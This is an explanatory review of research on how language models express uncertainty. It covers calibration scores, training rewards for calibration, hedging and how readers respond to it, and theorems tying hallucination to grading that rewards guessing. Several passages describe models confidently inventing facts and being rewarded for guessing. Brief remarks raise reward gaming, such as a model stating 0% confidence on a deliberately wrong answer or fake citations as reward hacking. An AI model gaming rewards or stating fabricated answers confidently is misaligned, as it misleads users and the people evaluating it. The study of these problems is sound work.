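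ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models, mostly newer, 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were spatial puzzles or exact calculations. Others called for a single word from a well-known book, or for something that only a witness could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 on its low reasoning setting and about 0.12 on the two higher ones.

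These scores partly reflect how much the models knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the answers right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. It did better than that, so its confidence must have been higher on average when it was right than when it was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 matched Gemini's score while being underconfident on all four kinds of question, so a model could get a top Brier score without being perfectly calibrated. On the questions for witnesses, the stronger models stated about 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, perhaps because the answer options contained more clues than the researchers intended.

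Good calibration on one test doesn't guarantee it on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models on the narrow task of identifying an author's age from written answers. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The models differed consistently in average confidence, so a high confidence rating was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

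Models may also be overconfident in an answer because it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models usually gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own output than when it appeared as the user's. Some wrong answers got close to 0% as the user's but up to 60% as the model's. If committing to an answer inflates confidence, asking for the confidence first should help. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), researchers asked models for their confidence on exam questions without letting them answer, and requested the answers separately. This significantly reduced overconfidence and made stated confidence more sensitive to difficulty.

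### How people compare

In 1977, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people are most overconfident on hard questions and can be underconfident on easy ones, a pattern now called the hard-easy effect. Their later review with Lawrence Phillips found that overconfidence was widespread on general knowledge questions of moderate or great difficulty. The models in *LifeEval* also showed the hard-easy effect.

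The effect can arise without vanity, though vanity is one possible cause in people. Someone who cannot tell hard questions from easy ones might stay about 75% confident throughout. She will look overconfident on a test where she gets 55% right and underconfident on one where she gets 95% right. Confidence that follows difficulty only loosely will produce a milder version of the same effect. Michael and colleagues favour this explanation for models as well as people. Models could also have picked up the pattern from human text, but this explanation doesn't require that.

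Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and free chatbots the same tasks in five studies between late 2023 and March 2025. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and also estimated how many they had got right overall. Each pair in the table shows the average number right, followed by the average estimate after the task.

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude Sonnet |
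|---|---|---|---|---|
| American football results (%) | 60.6 / 58.7 | 66.4 / 67.1 | 56.7 / 65.7 | – |
| Oscar winners (of 9) | 3.7 / 4.3 | 5.2 / 5.8 | 6.1 / 6.1 | – |
| Recognising sketches (of 20) | 12.4 / 12.9 | 12.5 / 16.1 | 0.9 / 14.4 | – |
| Trivia (of 22) | 11.5 / 9.7 | 13.8 / 17.2 | 9.8 / 16.5 | 16.2 / 15.1 |
| Life at an unnamed university (of 30) | 15.5 / 16.7 | 16.3 / 22.9 | 16.7 / 20.2 | 19.3 / 20.3 |

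The studies used different versions of the chatbots, and Gemini was still called Bard in the first. People look well calibrated in the table, partly because individual errors cancel out. On football, the average person's estimate was off by 15.7 percentage points, but the group as a whole was off by only 2. ChatGPT's estimates were off by 9.4 points on average. Claude Sonnet's estimates were more accurate than people's in both studies that included it, while Gemini's were usually too high.

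Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, depended more on the task than on whether a person or a machine was answering. On the sketches, people had an AUROC of 0.79, ChatGPT 0.76 and Gemini 0.74. On the trivia questions, which the researchers had made hard to look up, people scored 0.50, no better than chance, while Claude Sonnet scored 0.65. On questions about life at the university, for which no data were public, all scores were low, from 0.52 to 0.58.

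Only people learned from playing the sketch game. Their estimates were about half a sketch closer to the truth afterwards, on average. ChatGPT's estimates became less accurate, and Gemini raised its estimate from 10 to 14 after recognising about one sketch in twenty. Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on how the task felt, such as how easily a word came to mind, and that chatbots have no such experience. The trivia results make this explanation less convincing, because both Claude models' estimates improved after the task and people's did not.

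### Training models to be calibrated

Feedback can improve people's calibration, and Steyvers and Peters note that training can do something similar for models. The most direct way is to include calibration in the reward. Damani and colleagues had a model produce an answer and a confidence, and rewarded it with

reward = c − (q − c)²

This is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out as

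p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by setting its confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. So the model can't increase its expected reward by giving a worse answer for the sake of calibration.

Other combinations lack this guarantee. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for correctness doesn't always prevent this. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given at 50% confidence, scores an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0.

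The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small Chinese model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the needed paragraphs, so the model often lacked information. The last column of the table gives the average ECE on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
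| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward for correctness taught the model to answer but did not improve its confidence estimates. Its accuracy of 63%, ECE of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. The combined reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error.

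The model also analyzed its uncertainty in writing before stating a number, but most of the improvement came from the combined reward. Without the analysis, the ECE of the model trained with the combined reward rose only to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The gain carried over only partly to other subjects, where the average error was still large, at 0.21. In those subjects, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. On mathematics, a separate program trained to predict the model's mistakes was equally well calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), but it requires running a second large model. Well-calibrated stated confidence also doesn't necessarily come from the model's own sense of uncertainty. In models without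 this training, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that internal signals of accuracy and of stated confidence were almost unrelated.

Methods that need less computing have had mixed results. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state a confidence that matched the agreement among its repeated answers. The version the researchers had planned in advance failed, and the method worked only after they changed it. Zong and colleagues changed only the prompt, assigning points to each possible outcome and adding a few principles about truthfulness. On questions about obscure facts, this lowered GPT-5 mini's ECE from 0.172 to 0.104.

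*Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2024) reports that a neural network with random starting weights gives confident outputs before it has learned anything. To correct this, Cheon and Paik first train the network on random noise with random labels, an approach inspired by the brain's spontaneous activity before birth. Because there is no pattern to find, the network does best by giving every label the same probability, which is 10% each when there are ten. Training on real data then starts from low confidence, and confidence and accuracy rise together.

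They tested this on networks of two to six layers that sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The noise reduced calibration error in every condition, most of all in deeper networks with little data. It also lowered the networks' confidence on pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of the categories. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in April 2026. In its press release, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, KAIST presents it as a key technology for nearly all deep learning models and says it could address hallucination, among other problems.

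The experiments did not include a language model, which would have been far more expensive to train. Cheon and Paik expect the method to carry over because language models also output probabilities. But it may help them less, because the benefit was greatest where data were scarce and language models train on enormous amounts of text. In addition, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and became overconfident only in post-training, long after a warm-up on noise would have happened.

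## Words of doubt and how listeners take them

Chatbots rarely give a percentage unless someone asks for one, so users mostly judge how reliable an answer is from its wording. A hedge is a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "probably" or "I think". Hedges can fail because a model attaches them to the wrong answers or because readers misinterpret them. To check whether a model hedges the right answers, researchers compare its hedges with the answers it gives when asked the same question several times. To check how readers interpret hedges, they observe what readers conclude and do.

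An unsure model could also decline to answer, but it would then withhold many correct answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as current methods do. To cut its errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it has to discard 52% of its right answers. If it hedged instead, readers would still get those answers. The researchers would therefore count only confident errors as hallucinations. Part of the resulting drop in hallucinations comes from the new definition, since a hedged error is still an error, but a reader who has been warned can check the answer.

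### Hedges and repeated answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call a response faithful when its wording matches the model's own uncertainty. They took the model's confidence from its repeated answers, as the share of 20 that did not contradict the original. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by the wording. Another model, Gemini Ultra, scored this, and its scores generally agreed with a survey of how people read such phrases. For an answer that makes one claim,

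faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose readers take "may" to mean about 50%. A model answers that a bridge may have opened in 1931, and 11 of 20 repeated answers agree, so its confidence is 0.55. The hedge fits that confidence closely and scores 0.95 for faithfulness. If the model answers that the capital of France may be Paris, and all 20 repeats agree, the same hedge scores only 0.5 because it expresses doubt that the repeated answers don't show. An invented birthday stated without a hedge, and matched by only one of 20 repeats, scores 0.05.

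Faithfulness doesn't require the answer to be true. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital every time, without hedging, is faithful. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

To compare models, the 2024 study averaged faithfulness over all levels of confidence, giving each level equal weight. On this measure, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when simply asked to answer, and none hedged. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges followed the models' confidence only weakly.

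Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without instructions to hedge, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Liu and colleagues then wrote prompts that described the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. On questions about obscure facts, these prompts raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Without that description, the prompts raised it to 0.69, so the examples accounted for most of the gain. In 83% of comparisons, human judges preferred responses to the new prompts over responses to a plain instruction to hedge.

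A higher score doesn't prove that the hedges have become more informative, because a model could get 0.75 by presenting every answer as a fifty-fifty guess. If its confidence levels were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a decisiveness of 0.5 would be only 0.25 away from them on average.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, give a reason to doubt that models' hedges reliably reflect their confidence. They considered whether models might use hedges consistently but differently from people. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when its repeated answers agreed 90% of the time, a user could learn what the word meant for that model. Liu and Cohan calculated the average confidence associated with each hedge for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5, these averages differed from the confidence of individual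 sentences by 0.11 on similar questions and by 0.26 on other kinds of question.

The models also used different hedges at nearly the same level of confidence. Their rankings of hedges looked consistent across tasks largely because unhedged sentences counted as a category. When Liu and Cohan removed that category, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for the model Qwen3-32B. So readers can learn something from the presence of a hedge, but little from whether it is "probably" or "possibly". A *MetaFaith*-style prompt made the hedges even harder to tell apart in all four models that Liu and Cohan tried it on.

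Training may work better than prompting. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) took a model's own answers, added hedges that reflected how much those answers varied, and trained the model on the result. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first rewarded a model for giving each sentence a numerical confidence that matched its repeated answers. The model also predicted how well its numbers matched, and responses that were already more faithful than average counted for more in training if this prediction was accurate. A second model then turned the numbers into hedges that suited the reader. Using the model's predictions in training improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reward training, and the method carried over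 to tasks it had not been trained on. Separating the numbers from the wording may help because numbers are easier to keep consistent than words.

### What people think models know

A hedge that matches a model's confidence is useful only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The multiple-choice answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and the trivia answers from GPT-4o. Participants never saw the models' token probabilities.

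Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some gave no reasons, some gave short ones, and some ran to roughly 100 words. People were more confident in an answer when the opening phrase expressed more certainty. Their confidence also rose with length, so a long, fluent explanation can partly offset an expression of doubt. Yet long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.54, against 0.57 for a bare statement of the answer and the opening phrase). Steyvers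 and colleagues suspect that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality.

The researchers then kept only the responses in which the hedge matched the model's token probability, to simulate a model that hedges faithfully. People's confidence became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. They could tell which answers to doubt but did not know the correct ones. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

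### Why "likely" has no fixed value

"I am not sure" and "I am sure" are easy to tell apart, but the phrases in between are less clear. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question after different openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
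| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even so, readers were split on "pretty sure", which 52% took as good enough to act on.

Such disagreement arises partly because each of these words covers a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "likely" for any probability of at least 66%. Readers have to choose a value within the range, often based on what they already believe, so "likely" may suggest a higher probability for rain in Manchester than for an earthquake there. Hedges also have uses besides expressing doubt. Someone may say "I think you've left your lights on" while looking at the lights. Liu and Cohan point out that people's use of hedges also varies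 with culture, language and context.

Researchers can measure what a phrase means to the average reader. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a model wrote 50 versions of the same answer at five levels of confidence, and people rated such sentences. A developer could use these ratings to choose a model's hedges, but readers would still disagree about what a hedge means. Stating a number next to the hedge would reduce that disagreement, though people often misread numbers too.

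### How hedges change reliance

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges help people who can look things up. They gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…").

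| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. When the AI was right, people did about equally well in all three AI groups, so the hedges mainly helped when it was wrong. But people without the AI still did far better on the questions it got wrong.

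The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue that a particular answer was wrong, but it helped by making people check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They also caught more of the AI's unhedged errors than people who saw no hedges (44% against 33%), perhaps because a few hedges had made them wary of the whole system, and they were less willing to use it again. Such wariness is useful when an AI is wrong half the time, but would mostly waste time with one that is nearly always right.

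Well-placed hedges should do better, and a newer experiment supports this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) had people work with an AI over several turns and accept or reject its contributions. When only the wrong contributions were hedged, acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones barely changed. The researchers also tested hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, 69% of which were on errors. Acceptance of correct contributions that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%, and acceptance of errors that were not hedged rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. The comparisons for the model's own hedges were not statistically significant, but the pattern is plausible, because readers who see warnings on some answers may trust the others more.

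The effect of a warning also depends on the unit of text it covers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more, without helping them detect errors. Marking uncertainty on the relations between pieces of information made them click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have relied on the AI's warnings instead of checking for themselves.

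Access to AI can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI declined to commit to an answer in 36% of responses in one comparison and 44% in another. When people could ask an AI for advice, they almost never declined, although they were still free to. A chatbot that guesses may therefore lead someone to give a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know."

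### Caveats on every answer

Many chatbots warn that they can make mistakes, and a common objection is that users learn to ignore these warnings. The objection is sound when the warning appears every time. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong and all 100 carry the same hedge, a hedged answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, which is what the user would have assumed without the hedge. If the model instead hedges 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, 56% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 12% of the others, so the user knows which answers most need checking.

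Most of Kim and colleagues' participants who saw the hedges thought the AI had trouble with the question, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or had been programmed to add a caveat to medical advice. A reader who believes either of these has little reason to treat a hedge as a sign of doubt about that particular answer.

Kim and colleagues' experiment took about 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether people stop noticing hedges over weeks of use. The researchers warn that repeated use might change people's behaviour. Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with actual users.

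### A trainee's "I don't know"

Medicine already has routines for handling doubt. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026, Andrea Sikora, a pharmacist and AI researcher at the University of Colorado Anschutz, and her colleagues Celi and Abdulnour compared a trainee's "I don't know" with a model's. According to DeBonis's profile of Sikora, *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, language models tend not to say it by default, but interventions can help them identify and express uncertainty better.

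The experiments on hedging suggest why a model's doubt is harder to use than a trainee's. A supervisor who works with a trainee for months can learn how often "I think it's pneumonia" turns out to be right. Yona, Geva and Matias similarly argue that people trust doctors, who don't know everything, because they reliably distinguish a diagnosis from a hypothesis. A clinician could try to learn how often a model's hedged answers are right, but Liu and Cohan's results suggest that what she learned from its answers about drug doses might not hold for scans.

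A trainee who says "I don't know" can also pass the decision to someone more experienced, but a chatbot's user may have nobody to pass it to. Steyvers and colleagues' participants recognised doubtful answers but could not improve on them. Kim and colleagues' participants could search for themselves, and they did improve on doubtful answers. The same expression of doubt is therefore likely to be more useful to a doctor who can order another test than to a patient with no one else to ask.

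## Why models guess instead of saying "I don't know"

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none admitted ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example. The paper, published in *Nature*, revises the 2025 one that described the invented birthdays. It argues that pretraining produces a model that makes up facts, even if every sentence in the training text is true. It also argues that developers then have little incentive to stop the guessing, because most tests give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

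### How true text can lead to false answers

Training text contains falsehoods, which a model can repeat. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would still make errors even if its training text had none. Their proof compares the task of producing a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a test made up of single statements. Half are valid and occur as often as they do in the kind of text the model learns from. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If E is the number of possible errors, the model "accepts" a statement when its probability is above 1/E and "rejects" it otherwise. With V as the number of valid statements, the theorem is

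error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model's output is false. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ (delta), is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total share of the text.

The proof treats accepted errors and rejected valid statements separately. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model produces each one it accepts with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as high. For rejected valid statements, the proof uses the fact that when δ is small, the model must give all rejected statements together about as much probability as the text does. Little of that goes to the valid ones, because each gets at most 1/E and together they get at most V/E, so the rest goes to errors.

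Suppose someone's birthday is missing from the training data. Of the 365 possible dates, one is right and 364 are wrong. The model has no basis for favouring any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the test. Because it accepts no dates, δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

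When asked for the capital of France, the model gives nearly all its probability to "Paris" and rejects every other answer. It misclassifies nothing, so the theorem doesn't imply any errors. Models make few spelling errors for a different reason, because spelling follows patterns. Kalai and colleagues compare this with sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it would always make mistakes if it had to label each photograph with the pet's birthday.

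A model can also misclassify statements because it represents them badly. Early language models predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not use the "She" in "She lost it and was completely out of" to choose "her mind" over "his mind". DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" partly because it processes the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

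### Facts that appear once

A second theorem estimates how often a pretrained model will invent facts such as birthdays. It assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that there is only one way to write each of them. The training text may also contain replies of "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability,

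error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. Suppose the training data contain a billion statements about birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The two correction terms come to about 0.005 each. If δ is close to zero, the pretrained model will give a false birthday at least 19% of the time.

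The model may remember every birthday it has seen once, but facts seen only once also help estimate how many facts are missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. For example, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings so far are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is also about a fifth. Many birthdays appear only in a single obituary, which suggests that many others don't appear in the data at all. Capital cities appear many times, so the share seen only once is close to zero.

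The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training cannot depend on answers missing from the data. One can therefore treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, when the model's probabilities are already fixed, so no training method can prepare a model for them. The supplement also describes a program that comes close to the minimum error rate. It memorises every fact it sees, outputs "I don't know" as often as the text does, and otherwise guesses at random.

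According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between hallucinations and the singleton rate. But models often invent references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The singleton rate therefore gives a minimum for one kind of error but doesn't account for every hallucination.

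### Why a model that doesn't hallucinate must depart from its training text

Both theorems allow a model to avoid errors if δ is large, but pretraining keeps δ small. If δ were not close to zero, raising or lowering the probability of all accepted statements together would improve the model's predictions of the text, so training would make that change.

If people in the training text always answer a question about a birthday with a date, a model that always outputs "I don't know" puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the text. Its δ is then 1, and the theorem no longer rules out an error rate of zero. More generally, a model can avoid inventing birthdays only if it says "I don't know" more often than people do in its training text. Adding more "I don't know" replies to the text would not solve the problem, because the people writing them couldn't know which facts the model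 would fail to learn.

Kalai and colleagues therefore say that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, meaning that its outputs should not match the distribution of its training text. Such a model can still be well calibrated in the sense used earlier, because its stated confidence can match its accuracy. Departing from the training distribution doesn't by itself reduce hallucination, since a model can also depart from it by becoming overconfident, as GPT-4 did in post-training.

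The theorems explain why a pretrained model makes up facts, but not why it would still do so after post-training, when developers can change how often it says "I don't know".

### Why guessing beats leaving a blank

The second part of the argument starts with a proof about tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average. The question has a right answer and a finite number of possible answers, so at least one of them must have a probability above zero. The best guess therefore always scores higher on average than abstaining, however unlikely it is to be right. If a model guesses 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know, it will get about 3 right and 997 wrong, and still rank above a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

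This can affect how real models rank. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA, first with no added instructions and then telling them to always make a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
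| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its accuracy was lower in the first comparison because it abstained more often, not because it lacked knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues then examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. Search tools don't remove this incentive, because guessing still improves scores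 whenever a search finds nothing.

This last step, from benchmark scores to the behaviour of released models, is the least tested part of the argument. The *Nature* version contains no experiment in which a developer changes its benchmarks and gets a model that guesses less. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but don't separate their effects. Grading can also lead to guessing more directly, through training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) note in *Honesty over Accuracy* that a common form of post-training gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proof applies to that reward too, even if no one looks at benchmark rankings.

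### How large a penalty makes honesty pay

Human exams have the same problem, and some of them deduct points for wrong answers. The American SAT did so in earlier years, and the Indian engineering entrance exam JEE is another example. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a blank scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A student whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

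points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so that is the threshold for answering. A penalty of 1 gives 1/2, a penalty of 3 gives 3/4, and a penalty of 9 gives 9/10. The table shows the expected score at three levels of confidence, provided the confidence is accurate.

| Penalty | Answer if more than | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
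| 1 | 50% sure | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A small penalty for wrong answers removes only the reward for blind guessing. If each question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 20%, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. A student who can rule out one option should still guess.

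Giving partial credit for a blank has the same effect as penalizing a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a blank 0.75, a student should answer only when more than 75% sure, just as if a wrong answer lost 3 points and a blank scored 0.

Students usually know how an exam will be graded and when they are not taking one. Someone who bluffs about a date in a history exam wouldn't normally make up a train time for a friend, and would soon regret it if he did. Models are mostly given exam questions, which rarely mention how wrong answers count. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the question, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might specify that a wrong answer loses one point, or that only right answers count and the model should make its best guess. When the rule is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model does better depends on the penalty.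 Stating the rule means the same model can do well under any of the penalties. They want established benchmarks to adopt such rules because separate tests for hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

### An experiment with stated scoring rules

To see how scoring affects the case for reducing hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then checks whether its two answers agree. The system returns the first answer if they do and "I don't know" if they don't. The researchers ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without this check.

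Each cell in the table shows the result without the check, then with it. The first two columns come from questions that did not mention scoring. The third shows the score when the prompt announced a threshold of 50%, equivalent to a penalty of 1, and the last shows accuracy when the prompt asked for a best guess.

| Model | Right, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score at penalty 1, rule stated | Right, told to guess |
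|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 | 71% → 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 | 50% → 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 | 49% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 | 46% → 47% |

The check removed between a third and slightly more than two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It improved all the scores under the stated rules, including those at penalties of 3 and 9.

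Two details make the reversal less striking. First, with a penalty of 1, the check improves scores even when the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, rises from 0.43 to 0.52. So the penalty alone reverses the result in that case, and stating it mainly helps the models choose when to abstain. Without the check, GPT-5 scored only 0.05 under a hidden penalty of 1, compared with 0.18 under a stated one. Second, when the prompt asked for a best guess, the researchers changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which explains how accuracy could rise. This change fits the stated rule, but it means that the check differed from the one that lowered accuracy.

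At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A model that answers every question and gets 71% right still scores −0.16 at a penalty of 3 and −1.90 at a penalty of 9.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The four models did abstain more as the threshold rose, with one exception. Mohamadi and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they told 11 frontier models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The questions came from school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

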